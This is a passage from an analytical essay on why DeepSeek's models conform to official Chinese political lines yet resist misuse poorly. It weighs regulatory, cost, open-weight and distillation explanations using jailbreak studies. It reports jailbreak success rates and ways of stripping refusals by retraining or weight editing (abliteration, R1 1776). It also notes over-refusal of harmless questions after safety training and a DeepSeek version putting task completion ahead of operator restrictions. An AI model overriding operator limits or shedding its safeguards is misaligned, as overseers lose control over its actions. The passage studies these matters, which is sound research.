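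The largest difference is in politics. The official list has separate entries for subversion, national security and image, and separatism. DeepSeek has one subcategory for threats to national security, and possibly a second for "cults and superstition". Each subcategory has the same number of questions, so national security makes up only 3.6% of the questions. DeepSeek adds subjects that the standard doesn't list, including cybercrime, drugs, gambling, cruelty to animals and marriage ethics.

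DeepSeek very likely tested its models for political conformity, although its published taxonomy, taken alone, would suggest little interest in it. To follow the standard, the company would need separate question banks on all 31 risks, and companies don't usually publish what they prepare for a regulator. The taxonomy is better evidence of what DeepSeek wanted foreign scientists to see than of what it tested, so it belongs with the company's stated target, which leaves out political conformity.

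### How DeepSeek scores on the Chinese standard

Two Chinese groups have tested DeepSeek's models on questions built from the official risks. In *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,100 test cases covering the 31 risks in the 2024 document. Several of the researchers work at Beihang University or the security company 360, both of which later helped draft the national standard. GPT-4o and a Qwen model judged the answers, and people checked samples. The researchers didn't score the group of risks on specialised services because it needs expert judges.

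The table gives the share of unsafe answers to plain questions. The researchers compare the other models with DeepSeek's figures, which are for Chinese.

| Model | Core socialist values | Discrimination | Commercial violations | Others' rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.5% | 14.1% | 12.4% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 14.8% | 27.3% | 28.0% | 19.7% |
| Qwen-Max (Alibaba) | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
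| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 21.8% | 36.2% | 25.6% | 22.6% |
| Hunyuan (Tencent) | 2.0% | 8.4% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Moonshot | 2.5% | 14.3% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 7.9% | 26.3% | 25.6% | 15.7% |

All seven models do best, or within a point of their best, on core socialist values, as the legal explanation predicts. The prediction that Chinese developers should behave alike holds up less well. Under the same rules, the share of unsafe responses on those values ranges from 2.0% to 21.8%, and Chinese models also differ widely in how often they refuse political questions. Some of the spread in unsafe responses has a technical cause, because R1 and QwQ, the two worst models, both show their reasoning before they answer. Filters may also have helped models offered only as a hosted service, such as Hunyuan.

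If each risk has the same number of questions, about 9% of V3's answers in Chinese are unsafe, compared with about 22% of R1's. V3 would just meet the official 90% pass mark on these questions and R1 would miss it. R1 may still have passed its actual assessment, since the official questions may be easier and DeepSeek may have chosen its own. In English, the unsafe shares rise to about 13% for V3 and 61% for R1. This gap suggests that DeepSeek worked harder on Chinese output than on English, although the standard treats them alike. R1 gave unsafe answers to 59.5% of the English questions on core socialist values, but that category also includes violence and terrorism, so the figure doesn't contradict R1's template answers on Taiwan.

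The jailbreak results from the same study are more damaging to the popular argument about DeepSeek's priorities. With jailbreaks added to the Chinese questions, V3 gave unsafe answers 97% of the time on subversion and 100% on separatism, and R1 did so 91% and 89% of the time. Tencent's Hunyuan did so 1% of the time on each. DeepSeek's protection against forbidden political content was therefore about as easy to break with jailbreaks as its protection against weapons requests. People who argue that DeepSeek could have blocked requests about explosives because it blocked questions about Tiananmen are comparing plain political questions with jailbroken misuse requests.

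The state-owned telecoms company China Unicom ran the other test. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared R1 and V3 with older Chinese models. R1 refused 94.0% of the questions that violated official values, more than any other model in the comparison, but only 32.0% of the questions on discrimination. V3 refused 86.5% and 23.9%. Qwen1.5-32B, the best overall, refused 91.0% and 59.7%. No model refused more than 78% of all the questions, so the benchmark seems harsher than the official test, which has a 95% threshold, and these scores can't show whether a model would pass that test either.

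R1 rarely refused these questions, but the researchers recorded no harmful answers from it. On their multiple-choice test, R1 identified only 64.9% of value violations correctly, the lowest score of twelve models. But when one question asked about sovereignty over Ren'ai Reef, a disputed feature in the South China Sea, R1 gave a cautious statement instead of choosing an option. If the researchers scored that response as wrong, R1's low score partly reflects political caution.

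The legal explanation does not easily account for the discrimination gap. The standard has more questions on discrimination than on core socialist values (at least 450 against 400), and it requires refusals on both. A company that divided its effort according to the official tests would do about equally well on both, but DeepSeek's models do much worse on discrimination. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), China Unicom's follow-up, found the same unevenness in six smaller models that DeepSeek had retrained on R1's data. All six got worse at recognising discrimination, one by 25 points. On official values, the four larger models lost less than five points and the two smallest improved. The researchers then raised the R1 models' scores with about 50,000 training examples, so the weakness was fixable.

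The legal explanation could still hold if companies fear a political mistake more than a discriminatory one. This is plausible, and the duty to file in Article 17 supports it. But Article 21 sets the same penalties for both, and the penalties reported in 2026 were for missing labels. Discrimination may also simply be harder to train for, since it has fewer identifying names and dates than Tiananmen does.

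The rules also don't explain the changes between DeepSeek's versions well. In CAISI's test, the share of official talking points in Chinese-language answers rose sharply from R1 to R1-0528, then fell by more than half in V3.1. The national standard was published in April 2025, a month before the rise, but had not yet taken effect when the share fell. The law seems to set a minimum, with other factors determining how far each version exceeds it.

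### Compliance and endorsement

More basically, the legal explanation is compatible with intent. A restaurant that washes its knives because inspectors check them is still trying to have clean knives. Likewise, if DeepSeek trained its models to give official answers in order to pass a security assessment, the law explains why the company has that target without showing that the target belongs to someone else.

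The evidence for legal pressure makes it more likely that DeepSeek trained for political conformity on purpose. A company whose model must pass a test on 31 named risks with its unfiltered output is unlikely to have left the result to chance. The legal explanation does compete with the claim that DeepSeek wants official answers for their own sake, and the model's answers alone aren't enough to tell the two apart.

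DeepSeek helped draft the standard, which could be a sign of support, but companies also join committees to keep the tests practical, and 40 other organisations took part. DeepSeek's taxonomy and prompt are also inconclusive. Both barely mention politics, but a company might do that out of embarrassment, indifference or a sense that foreign readers wouldn't care.

The legal explanation could be tested on a model that DeepSeek trained only for customers abroad and never offered to the Chinese public, because the 2023 measures wouldn't apply to it. If that model still gave the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, even though DeepSeek had paid to train it separately and knew that foreign buyers disliked that position, obedience to the measures would not be enough to explain the answer. Officials might still have pressured DeepSeek outside the written rules, and no test of a model could rule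 that out.

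## Testing the resource explanation: what safety training costs

The resource explanation is that DeepSeek built R1 quickly and cheaply with a small team, and had little staff, time or computing power left to train it to refuse misuse. This doesn't explain R1's political conformity unless it is combined with part of the legal explanation. The combined account is that DeepSeek did the safety work that Chinese regulators checked and lacked the resources for the rest.

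If DeepSeek lacked the resources to train for more than the rules required, R1 should be weak on every risk the rules didn't cover, and the refusals of DeepSeek's models should improve as the company gains money and staff. CAISI's hijacking results fit the first prediction. The discrimination results fit it less well, because the official tests cover discrimination and DeepSeek's models still did badly on it.

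DeepSeek's models would show much the same weaknesses if safety were a low priority, meaning the company could have afforded better refusals but spent its effort elsewhere. The cost of training a model to refuse helps to separate this explanation from a small budget, because a small budget can't be the reason a model lacks something that costs almost nothing.

### What DeepSeek spent on R1

The $294,000 that DeepSeek reports for R1 covers only computing. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* calculates it from 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. R1 itself took 41,000 of those hours, and creating its supervised examples took 5,000. The other 101,000 went into R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems alone. The $294,000 excludes salaries, data labelling, trial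 runs on a smaller model and the roughly $6 million for the base model. Scientific American compares this with tens of millions of dollars for rival models.

Harmlessness questions made up under 8% of R1's reinforcement learning data. DeepSeek used about 80,000 reasoning problems (26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic), 66,000 questions on helpfulness and 12,000 on harmlessness. The supervised examples were also mostly reasoning problems. General queries were 22% of those examples but only about 6% of the text, because they were much shorter than the mathematics and code. DeepSeek doesn't say how many of the general examples were refusals.

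Harmlessness training probably used very little computing. R1's second round of reinforcement learning included general questions only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. If every step used the same amount of computing and DeepSeek drew questions in proportion to the size of each set, harmlessness training took 400/1,700 × 12/158, or about 1.8%, of that round. Even if the round used all of R1's 41,000 hours, that comes to about 730 hours, or $1,500. The estimate is crude, but DeepSeek could probably have used ten times as many harmlessness questions for about $15,000 in computing.

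Human labor was probably the larger expense, since people may have had to label many of the 106,000 prompts used to train the safety reward model. The small share of harmlessness questions also doesn't prove a lack of effort, because a model may need fewer examples to learn to refuse than to learn mathematics.

DeepSeek also seems to have put little effort into reporting on safety at first. Scientific American reports that the company added details about R1's safety eight months after releasing the model, in response to comments from peer reviewers.

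### Staff and money since R1

DeepSeek hasn't said how many of its staff work on safety. *DeepSeek hires 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, application*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, puts the core team behind R1 at about 150 people in early 2025 and total headcount at more than 300 by the release of V4. The first figure covers only the core team, but the company clearly grew.

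On 25 June 2026 DeepSeek announced that it would at least double the staff of every department. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments* lists some of the roles, including product management and deep learning research. None of the listed roles is in safety, but this is weak evidence because the notice covered 33 job categories. DeepSeek later opened about 150 more positions, all in engineering.

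ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gives an idea of what a dedicated safety team requires. The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that Seed, ByteDance's AI research unit, formed a safety team and set out to recruit ten researchers for it, promising them computing resources comparable to those of the teams building its main models. The Chinese newspaper The Paper called Seed the first leading Chinese AI lab to set up a safety and alignment division. If that's right, DeepSeek had no such division at the time, though it must have had people working on safety to build its risk control system and train V4 to refuse. Ten researchers would be about 3% of a staff of 300.

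By then, money was no longer an obvious obstacle either. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in June 2026, including about 20 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Among the outside investors, only a state-backed fund got voting rights, and Liang told the investors that he puts basic research ahead of short-term profit. Most of them therefore could not have forced him to cut spending on safety.

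DeepSeek could easily pay for ten safety researchers, though it is much poorer than OpenAI and Anthropic even after its later round of about 100 billion yuan. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*.

The models' safety did improve as the company grew. V4 Pro refused all of FAR.AI's plain harmful requests. Those results came out before the June funding but after much of the growth in staff. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that Fangcun, a Chinese AI safety company, found substantial safety gains in DeepSeek's version 4.1. In several areas the model approached or matched leading closed models, but it sometimes put finishing a task ahead of the operator's restrictions. The article gives no scores, so it's hard to tell how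 large the gains were.

This timing fits both the resource explanation and a change in priorities. During the same period DeepSeek faced a new version of China's AI safety framework, more criticism of its jailbreak results, and customers who wanted agents they could trust. Any of these could have made the company care more about safety, even without extra money.

Published test results don't help much in measuring effort. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, cites the research firm SemiAnalysis's count of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies, of which only 3.6%, or about 31, had published safety test results. DeepSeek's silence about its reported internal evaluation of frontier risks is therefore normal among its peers and doesn't show whether the company spent much on the evaluation. The same report says DeepSeek's December 2026 policy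 bases its red lines, the limits a model must not cross, mainly on expert judgment.

### How reasoning training can weaken refusals

A developer can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. The same weights produce a model's refusals and its mathematics, so training on one can change the other. For most of R1's reinforcement learning, the score depended on whether the model's answer was right. A refusal scores nothing under that system, so training pushes the model towards always answering.

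R1-Zero shows this kind of side effect on a different skill. DeepSeek started it from V3-Base, the version of V3 before any post-training, and rewarded it mainly for correct answers. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, V3-Base scored 58.6% and R1-Zero scored 46.6%. DeepSeek was not trying to make the model worse at following instructions. For R1, it added instruction-following data to the training, and the score rose to 83.3%, close to V3's 86.1%.

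Refusals didn't recover in the same way. In DeepSeek's own jailbreak tests, R1 gave unsafe answers more than twice as often as V3. DeepSeek post-trained both models from V3-Base in different ways, so R1's reasoning training didn't wear away refusals that V3 had learned. R1 was trained on far more reasoning data and learned weaker refusals.

R1's refusals could still have eroded somewhat during its own training. Its supervised examples included some that DeepSeek had made for V3, and these may have contained refusals. R1 then went through 1,300 steps of reinforcement learning on reasoning before the harmlessness questions were added. Those steps may have weakened the refusals, and the last 400 steps may not have fully restored them. DeepSeek could check this by testing the intermediate versions of R1, but its published safety tables don't include them.

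The form of the safety examples may also matter. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained small reasoning models on examples in which the model reasons about a safety policy before it answers. When they removed the reasoning from the examples, the share of safe responses was 18.5 percentage points lower on average. If the refusals that DeepSeek reused from V3 contained no reasoning, R1 would have learned less from them. But the effect may be negligible at R1's size, since the gap was about 36 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and only 5 for one with 8 billion.

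Reasoning training doesn't necessarily weaken refusals. OpenAI's o1, which also reasons before it answers, did far better than R1 on DeepSeek's jailbreak prompts, though filters may have helped it. V3.1 also did better with reasoning turned on than off. R1's weaker refusals are therefore poor evidence that DeepSeek wanted a more permissive model than V3, but they leave open why the company didn't strengthen them.

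### The price of each behaviour

Two experiments show how little it can take to teach a model either political conformity or misuse refusal.

Naseh and colleagues tried to pass R1's censorship on to a small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They added a few questions about Taiwan, with R1's patriotic template answers, to 1,000 reasoning examples that other researchers had used to improve models' mathematics. They trained the model on the whole set and then asked it 200 other questions about Taiwan. With 30 added examples, it censored 191 of its answers (95.5%).

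Ten examples were enough to reach a rate of 82%. When the researchers replaced the ten patriotic answers with one fixed refusal, the rate rose to 98.5%, possibly because identical text is easier to memorise.

Wang and colleagues worked on refusals instead. They gave R1 about 41,000 harmful requests from 18 public sources, each with a written safety policy, and asked it to reason from the policy to an answer. GPT-4o scored the results, and the researchers kept only the examples with full marks, then cut these to 1,000 while keeping a balance of topics. They trained five models on these examples, all made by DeepSeek by distilling R1 into smaller Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

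| | Censoring questions about Taiwan | Refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 30, added to 1,000 on reasoning | 1,000 |
| Result | 95.5% of new Taiwan questions censored | Safe answers rose from 54% to 94% on average |
| Effect on skill | Between a 3-point loss and a 3-point gain on three tests, compared with no added examples | 1.1-point average loss across five tests |
| Side effects | More censorship on other topics, and some science answers without reasoning | Many harmless questions refused |

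More data didn't necessarily help with refusals. On the two smallest models, training on Wang and colleagues' 1,000 examples produced safe answers about 21 percentage points more often than training on SafeChain, an earlier set of 40,000 safety examples. DeepSeek's 12,000 harmlessness questions should therefore have been numerous enough, although they served a different kind of training. The weak point may have been their content or how DeepSeek used them.

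The two behaviours need similar numbers of training examples when compared at the same breadth. Taiwan is one of the 96 sensitive topics in Naseh and colleagues' study. Thirty examples for each topic would come to 2,880, and fewer might be enough, since censorship spread to other topics in their experiment. So a few thousand examples might be enough for either behaviour.

Wang and colleagues' method would probably have been cheap even for R1. Training their model with 8 billion parameters took 45 minutes on eight graphics chips, or six chip-hours. R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 84 times as many. If computing time grew in proportion, the same training would take about 500 chip-hours. At the rental price DeepSeek assumes, that would cost about $1,000, or 0.3% of the computing cost it reports for R1. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because the chips differ and training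 a very large model has extra overheads, but ten times the cost would still be only about 3%.

DeepSeek could not have copied the method exactly before releasing R1, since R1 generated the examples. But it had R1 for four months before it released the R1-0528 update.

### What low cost implies

The Taiwan experiment weakens one argument about DeepSeek's intent, which is that R1's censorship of every question on 66 topics required a large and expensive campaign. A few thousand examples might have been enough, so a small, deliberate effort to satisfy the regulator could have produced the same result.

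The 30 examples in the experiment were 3% of the training data. The same share of R1's supervised set would be more than 23,000 examples, which are less likely than 30 to get in by accident. Nobody knows whether the share or the number matters more at that scale. Qwen is also a Chinese model and may already have leaned towards official answers, so a model without that leaning might need more examples.

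A company that could afford to train R1 could afford 1,000 good safety examples, yet R1 still complied with many harmful requests that were stated plainly. Low priority explains this better than lack of money. When asked plainly, DeepSeek's models also followed the official line more reliably than they refused harmful requests, even though basic training for both seems to be cheap.

### How far the argument holds

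Training a model to give basic refusals costs much less than making it robust to jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues' best model gave safe answers to 93.6% of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. But if each attempt had an independent 6.4% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 48% chance of succeeding at least once.

OpenAI trains its models to reason about safety policies through a longer process that combines supervised examples with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues describe this process as expensive and dependent on proprietary data. Even American companies with far more money haven't eliminated jailbreaks, since CAISI's jailbreak sometimes worked on their models too. R1's team may therefore have been unable to match those companies' resistance to jailbreaks in January 2025.

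V4 Pro refused FAR.AI's plain requests but complied with its jailbreaks, so it seems to have received the cheap part of safety training but not the expensive part.

In Wang and colleagues' study, safety training removed about 85% of the smallest model's unsafe answers and about 88% of the largest model's, which helps answer another objection, that small models may be easier to change than large ones. The improvement did shrink from 54.5 points for the smallest model to 27.7 for the largest, but the larger models were safer to begin with and had less room to improve. The result is encouraging for larger models, although R1 is about 20 times the size of the largest one tested.

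Other developers have retrained the full-size R1 to remove its political censorship. Perplexity, an American AI search company, used 40,000 prompts on about 300 topics, according to Naseh and colleagues. That is far more than the 30 or 1,000 examples in the small experiments, which may therefore understate how many the full-size model needs, unless Perplexity used more than necessary.

Refusal training also has drawbacks that don't appear in a computing budget, since companies lose customers when their models refuse ordinary questions. Two models trained on Wang and colleagues' examples refused about 31% of harmless questions that sounded risky. Adding as many as 915 examples of harmless requests cut this to about 22%, but the models then gave safe answers 3.7 percentage points less often.

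Small losses of skill also matter, because DeepSeek's reputation rested on results like R1's 79.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. Wang and colleagues' safety training usually caused a loss of one to three points, enough to put R1 behind o1. A team that wanted to match o1 might reasonably have decided to limit safety training, but that would have been a choice about priorities.

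The resource explanation therefore works best for the jailbreak results of early 2025. It works less well for R1's failures on plain requests, which were cheap to reduce, and it became less convincing as DeepSeek grew. The V3.2 jailbreak from social media still worked on V4 Pro, by which time the company had more than 300 staff. Training a model to resist one known attack takes far less work than training it to resist new ones. But DeepSeek may not have noticed the post, which would be more likely if few people there worked on safety.

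## Testing the open-source explanation: leaving safeguards to whoever deploys the model

The open-source explanation is that DeepSeek left strong refusals out of its models, including R1, on principle. A company that publishes weights can't control what people do with them, so on this view whoever runs the model is responsible for preventing misuse.

### The case for deployer responsibility

The argument begins with how easily people can change published weights. Someone who downloads a model can retrain it on examples of compliance, or use abliteration, which edits the weights directly to stop the model from refusing. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a position paper, offers developers a checklist of these risks, including that no technical mechanism enforces usage rules and that a little extra training can degrade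 a model's safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for two open-weight models, states that the company can't add protections or revoke access after release.

If refusals trained into the weights can be removed, they mainly stop people who wouldn't bother to remove them. A deployer can do more, because it can see what its users ask, close accounts, and update a filter on the day a new jailbreak appears. Deployers also need different restrictions. A security firm testing its own network wants exploit code that a homework app should never write, and a developer that trains in strict refusals imposes the same limits on both. A developer may therefore reasonably publish a lightly restricted model, protect its own app with filters, and advise other deployers to do the same.

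In the safety report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek twice advises deployers to add their own safeguards. It acknowledges that open release brings a risk of misuse, and recommends that developers who build services on R1 "implement a similar risk control system to mitigate ethical and safety concerns". It adds that they can adapt the safety standards to their own needs. Deployers can follow this advice because DeepSeek printed its review prompt and anyone can download V3, though they would have to write their own keyword list.

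The argument fails when the deployer is the person misusing the model. Someone who rents a server to run R1 for fraud won't install a filter, so the only obstacle is whatever refusals DeepSeek trained into the model. A determined fraudster could remove those, but a lazy or unskilled one might give up.

The position paper also argues that developers of open models owe deployers concrete, testable disclosures instead of general disclaimers. DeepSeek's tables comparing R1's safety with and without risk control are a good disclosure of this kind, but DeepSeek published them eight months after releasing the weights. If it was relying on deployers to add safeguards in January 2025, it had a strong reason to tell them then how much protection R1 needed.

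Openness alone also does not explain R1's weakness under jailbreaks. DeepSeek attributes the greater weakness of open models to the lack of a risk control system in local copies. But Qwen2.5, which it counts among those models, did about as well as GPT-4o in DeepSeek's jailbreak tests, while R1 did much worse.

### Where each behaviour sits

The case for leaving safeguards to deployers applies to politics as much as to weapons. A company running R1 for the Chinese public can filter questions about Taiwan, which a company running it in France has no need to do. A developer acting consistently on this view would put both kinds of safeguard in its hosted service and leave them largely out of the weights.

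| Behaviour and layer | Prediction | Result for R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse refusal in the hosted service | Strong | Strong: 4.3% unsafe answers under jailbreaks |
| Misuse refusal in the weights | Weak | Weak: 85.9% unsafe answers under jailbreaks |
| Political conformity in the hosted service | Present | Present: the API blocked some prompts and the app withdrew some answers |
| Political conformity in the weights | Absent | Present: template answers to over 94% of sensitive questions in one test |

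The prediction fails only in the last row. DeepSeek filtered political content in its service and also trained the official answers into the weights. Fortune (2025) reports that the app replaced a long answer about abuses against Uyghurs in Xinjiang with a stock message. Naseh and colleagues say that R1 was, as far as they knew, the first model whose local censorship persisted in private copies. Researchers had previously seen such censorship mainly in web chatbots.

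The asymmetry is smaller than it looks in the table, because the two rows on weights compare different kinds of question. R1 handled most plain harmful requests safely, so its weights were trained to refuse some misuse, and its protection against forbidden political content also collapsed under jailbreaks. DeepSeek trained both behaviours into R1 only shallowly, though the political training covered plain questions more completely.

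If deployers should supply the safeguards, DeepSeek should supply them wherever it is the deployer. Yet known jailbreaks worked on V4 Pro through the company's own API at least 98% of the time. DeepSeek could answer that most API customers build their own products and so are deployers themselves. Trying the same jailbreaks in DeepSeek's consumer app would test that answer. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy also moves away from leaving safeguards entirely to deployers, since it requires committee approval before the company publishes its more capable models.

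### Two replies

Defenders of the open-source explanation can argue that the app and the download use the same model, so removing the official answers for release would have required a second version. The computing was affordable, since retraining on 40,000 examples at roughly $1 each would cost about $40,000. But someone at a company in Hangzhou would also have had to write frank answers about Tiananmen, which is a stronger reason not to make a second version than the cost.

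DeepSeek's smaller models support this reply. Naseh and colleagues gave the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored to the six models that DeepSeek distilled from it, and each model censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them. This measure wouldn't count slanted answers, but the difference from R1 is very large. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) states that R1's censorship transfers to models distilled from it. That is true of Naseh and colleagues' deliberate Taiwan experiment but hardly of the distilled models that DeepSeek released. Most people who ran "DeepSeek" on a laptop were using one of those released models, since the full R1 is too large. So the company did publish weights almost free of template answers when that took no extra work.

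The reply explains how political conformity ended up in the downloadable model, but not why strong misuse refusals didn't. If DeepSeek had trained such refusals into the model, everyone who downloaded it would have received them with no extra effort. Instead, the company relied mostly on a filter to prevent misuse, but used both training and a filter for politics. A belief in openness gives no reason to treat the two differently. The Chinese safety standard gives DeepSeek a reason to do so, because it tests unfiltered output and barely covers misuse.

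Another possible reply is that DeepSeek feared liability for what its published weights might produce. The 2023 measures don't mention publishing weights, but a company based in China might not want to rely on that. R1's MIT licence disclaims liability towards users, which would help little if officials objected. The same fear should have made DeepSeek careful about the six smaller models, which carried its name and answered nearly all the questions that R1 wouldn't, though perhaps nobody checked them. A company worried about liability in general would also worry about explosives, so the reply works only if DeepSeek feared political trouble more than misuse, which is a version of the legal explanation.

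### Other developers that publish weights

OpenAI accepts the premises of the deployer argument and still trained refusals into its open models. Its gpt-oss models came out in August 2025, about seven months after R1. The model card warns that determined attackers could retrain them to bypass refusals, and that some businesses will need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products. OpenAI nevertheless:

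- filtered hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, out of the pretraining text;
- trained the models to reason about its safety policies and refuse accordingly;
- trained them to put a deployer's instructions above a user's, so that deployers could set their own limits.

When OpenAI added known jailbreaks to requests about non-violent crime, the larger model avoided unsafe answers 97.9% of the time, against 98.0% for o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. On harder conversations about non-violent crime, without jailbreaks, the larger model did so 69.2% of the time and o4-mini 65.8%. OpenAI ran these tests itself and used models to grade the answers under its own policies, so the percentages can't be compared with DeepSeek's. The tests do show that a developer can publish the weights of a model that refuses about as well as its closed models.

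OpenAI also left it to deployers to filter the models' visible reasoning before showing it to users. It had put no training pressure on that reasoning, because such pressure might teach a model to hide its intentions. R1 needs the same precaution, since its reasoning accounts for many of its failures on HarmBench. Unlike DeepSeek, OpenAI warned developers on the day of release.

The two companies also prepared differently for people removing the refusals. OpenAI retrained a copy of its larger model to comply with harmful requests, trained it further in biology and hacking, and measured what it could do. It concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for "High" risk. It also argued that the release would add little danger because existing open models came close to the same biological capability. R1-0528 was at first the main model in that comparison, so OpenAI was using DeepSeek's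 earlier release to help justify its own.

This conclusion holds only for a given level of capability. In CAISI's evaluations, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on a test of writing exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 later scored 32%. GLM-5.2 resists jailbreaks relatively well, but it never refused any of ten exploit-writing tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. As open models improve, a lightly restricted release gives users more capability, so the developer needs a stronger reason for it. DeepSeek's new rule is to test models without their safeguards before publishing them, which is much the same approach as OpenAI's.

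Meta's record supports the open-source explanation more strongly. Meta is another leading open developer, had published weights for years and had no Chinese regulator to satisfy, and its Llama 3.1 405B resisted jailbreaks almost as poorly as R1 in Cisco's test. Meta also publishes its Llama-Guard classifier for deployers to run beside a model, as a developer would if it seriously believed that safeguards should be left to deployers. There is little evidence on how Llama answers political questions about China, and Naseh and colleagues used a Llama model only to screen out unsafe questions.

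The results for Alibaba, another Chinese developer, differ from DeepSeek's mainly on misuse. In DeepSeek's HarmBench tests, Qwen2.5 scored well above V3 and R1 run without risk control. On politics the two companies look more alike. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports that Qwen3 Max, which Alibaba offers only as a hosted service, returned server errors on sensitive prompts, which suggests a filter. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for alignment with the Communist Party in the downloadable weights of Qwen3-8B.

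Moonshot, a Beijing company, seems to limit its political conformity largely to Chinese. CAISI found that its Kimi K2 Thinking aligned with about 26% of official talking points in Chinese, roughly as many as R1-0528, but with 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. This is closer to what a company would do if it wanted to satisfy its home regulator and leave foreign users alone, although Chinese training text could produce the same gap. Moonshot also filters its own service. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on that service with the official weights on another company's servers, where no filter ran. But reasoning was on in one set-up and off in the other, so a difference between them wouldn't isolate the filter's effect.

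Across these companies, publishing weights is not associated with either weak resistance to misuse or political conformity. Open models range from R1, which resists misuse poorly, to GLM-5.2, which resists it better, and political conformity appears in the Chinese ones. Openness may have made DeepSeek more relaxed about R1's weak refusals, but it can't be why R1 gives the Chinese government's official answers about Taiwan.

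### R1 1776

Open weights also let outsiders undo a developer's choices, as Perplexity did in early 2025 when it retrained R1 and published the result as R1 1776. Perplexity had a commercial motive. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* explains that a model that evades questions about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan is less useful for financial analysis.

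Perplexity had human experts identify about 300 topics that the Communist Party censors. It then built a multilingual classifier to recognise questions on those topics and used it to collect 40,000 prompts from consenting users. The hard part was finding accurate, well-reasoned answers to train on, and The Decoder notes that Perplexity hasn't disclosed where it got them. The model card for Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports that people and language models checked the model on more than 1,000 examples, and that it reasoned as well as the original R1.

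Naseh and colleagues independently tested R1 1776 on their 10,030 prompts and found no censored answers. They also compared its answers with those the original R1 gave when forced to start reasoning. GPT-4.1 judged the original's answer more accurate 58% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 did so 62.5% of the time. In one case, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests, while the original R1 got his history right. Both judges are OpenAI models and could share blind spots, but the result suggests that R1 had learned the facts but was trained not to give them.

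*Six misconceptions about large language models* describes another method, in which researchers find the parameters most closely associated with censorship and edit or remove them. The resulting models also answer political questions while keeping most of their benchmark performance.

How easily the behaviour can be removed is weak evidence of whether DeepSeek put it there on purpose. Refusals to help with weapons are also easy to remove from open models, and OpenAI certainly meant to train those. Even a developer determined to have its model give official answers everywhere couldn't have made them permanent in published weights, so the behaviour would be removable whether the developer was determined or careless.

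DeepSeek's licence is slightly more informative, because it allows anyone to retrain R1 and publish the result. A company that wanted to spread the official line abroad might have forbidden this, though it would have struggled to enforce the ban. Allowing retraining would also do little to hinder that goal, since most businesses that build on R1 will never retrain it on politics. Qiu and colleagues warn that R1's suppression can pass into other companies' products without the users knowing.

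## Testing the distillation explanation: what Western model outputs would pass on

The distillation explanation is that DeepSeek's models were trained on text written by American models and picked up their abilities but not their caution. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, argues in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that a developer who copies a rival's model without permission will probably end up with a model that lacks the rival's safeguards, but gives no measurements. Whether the safeguards carry over depends on which of the rival's answers the developer collects.

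### How a student learns from a teacher

Researchers call the model that supplies the text the teacher and the model that trains on it the student. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects), by Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models, traces the term "distillation" to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. In the original method, the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives each possible next word. A company can't do this through a rival's API, because the API doesn't reveal enough information. It can only collect the teacher's text and train the student to predict it, as with any other supervised examples.

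The student therefore learns how the teacher handles the kinds of request in the data, and mostly keeps its earlier behaviour on other kinds. Suppose a teacher refuses 95% of harmful requests and a developer collects 100,000 of its answers. If every request is a mathematics problem, the data contains no refusals. If 1% of the requests are harmful, it contains about 950, close to the 1,000 examples that Wang and colleagues used to make small models much safer. They picked their examples for quality, so 950 ordinary refusals would probably improve safety less.

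Filtering can remove refusals from the outputs a student model learns from. When DeepSeek built R1's reasoning examples, it sampled several answers to each problem and kept only the correct ones. A developer that applied the same rule to a rival's answers to mathematics problems would discard any refusals, even if it gave no thought to safety. A student can also lose caution that it already had, as DeepSeek's small distilled models did on discrimination.

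| What the developer collects from the teacher | Likely effect on misuse refusal | Likely effect on political questions about China |
|---|---|---|
| Only mathematics, code and reasoning | The student learns no refusals and may lose some | The student keeps its earlier answers |
| Ordinary conversation, including harmful requests | The student refuses as the teacher does | The student answers frankly, with a Western framing |
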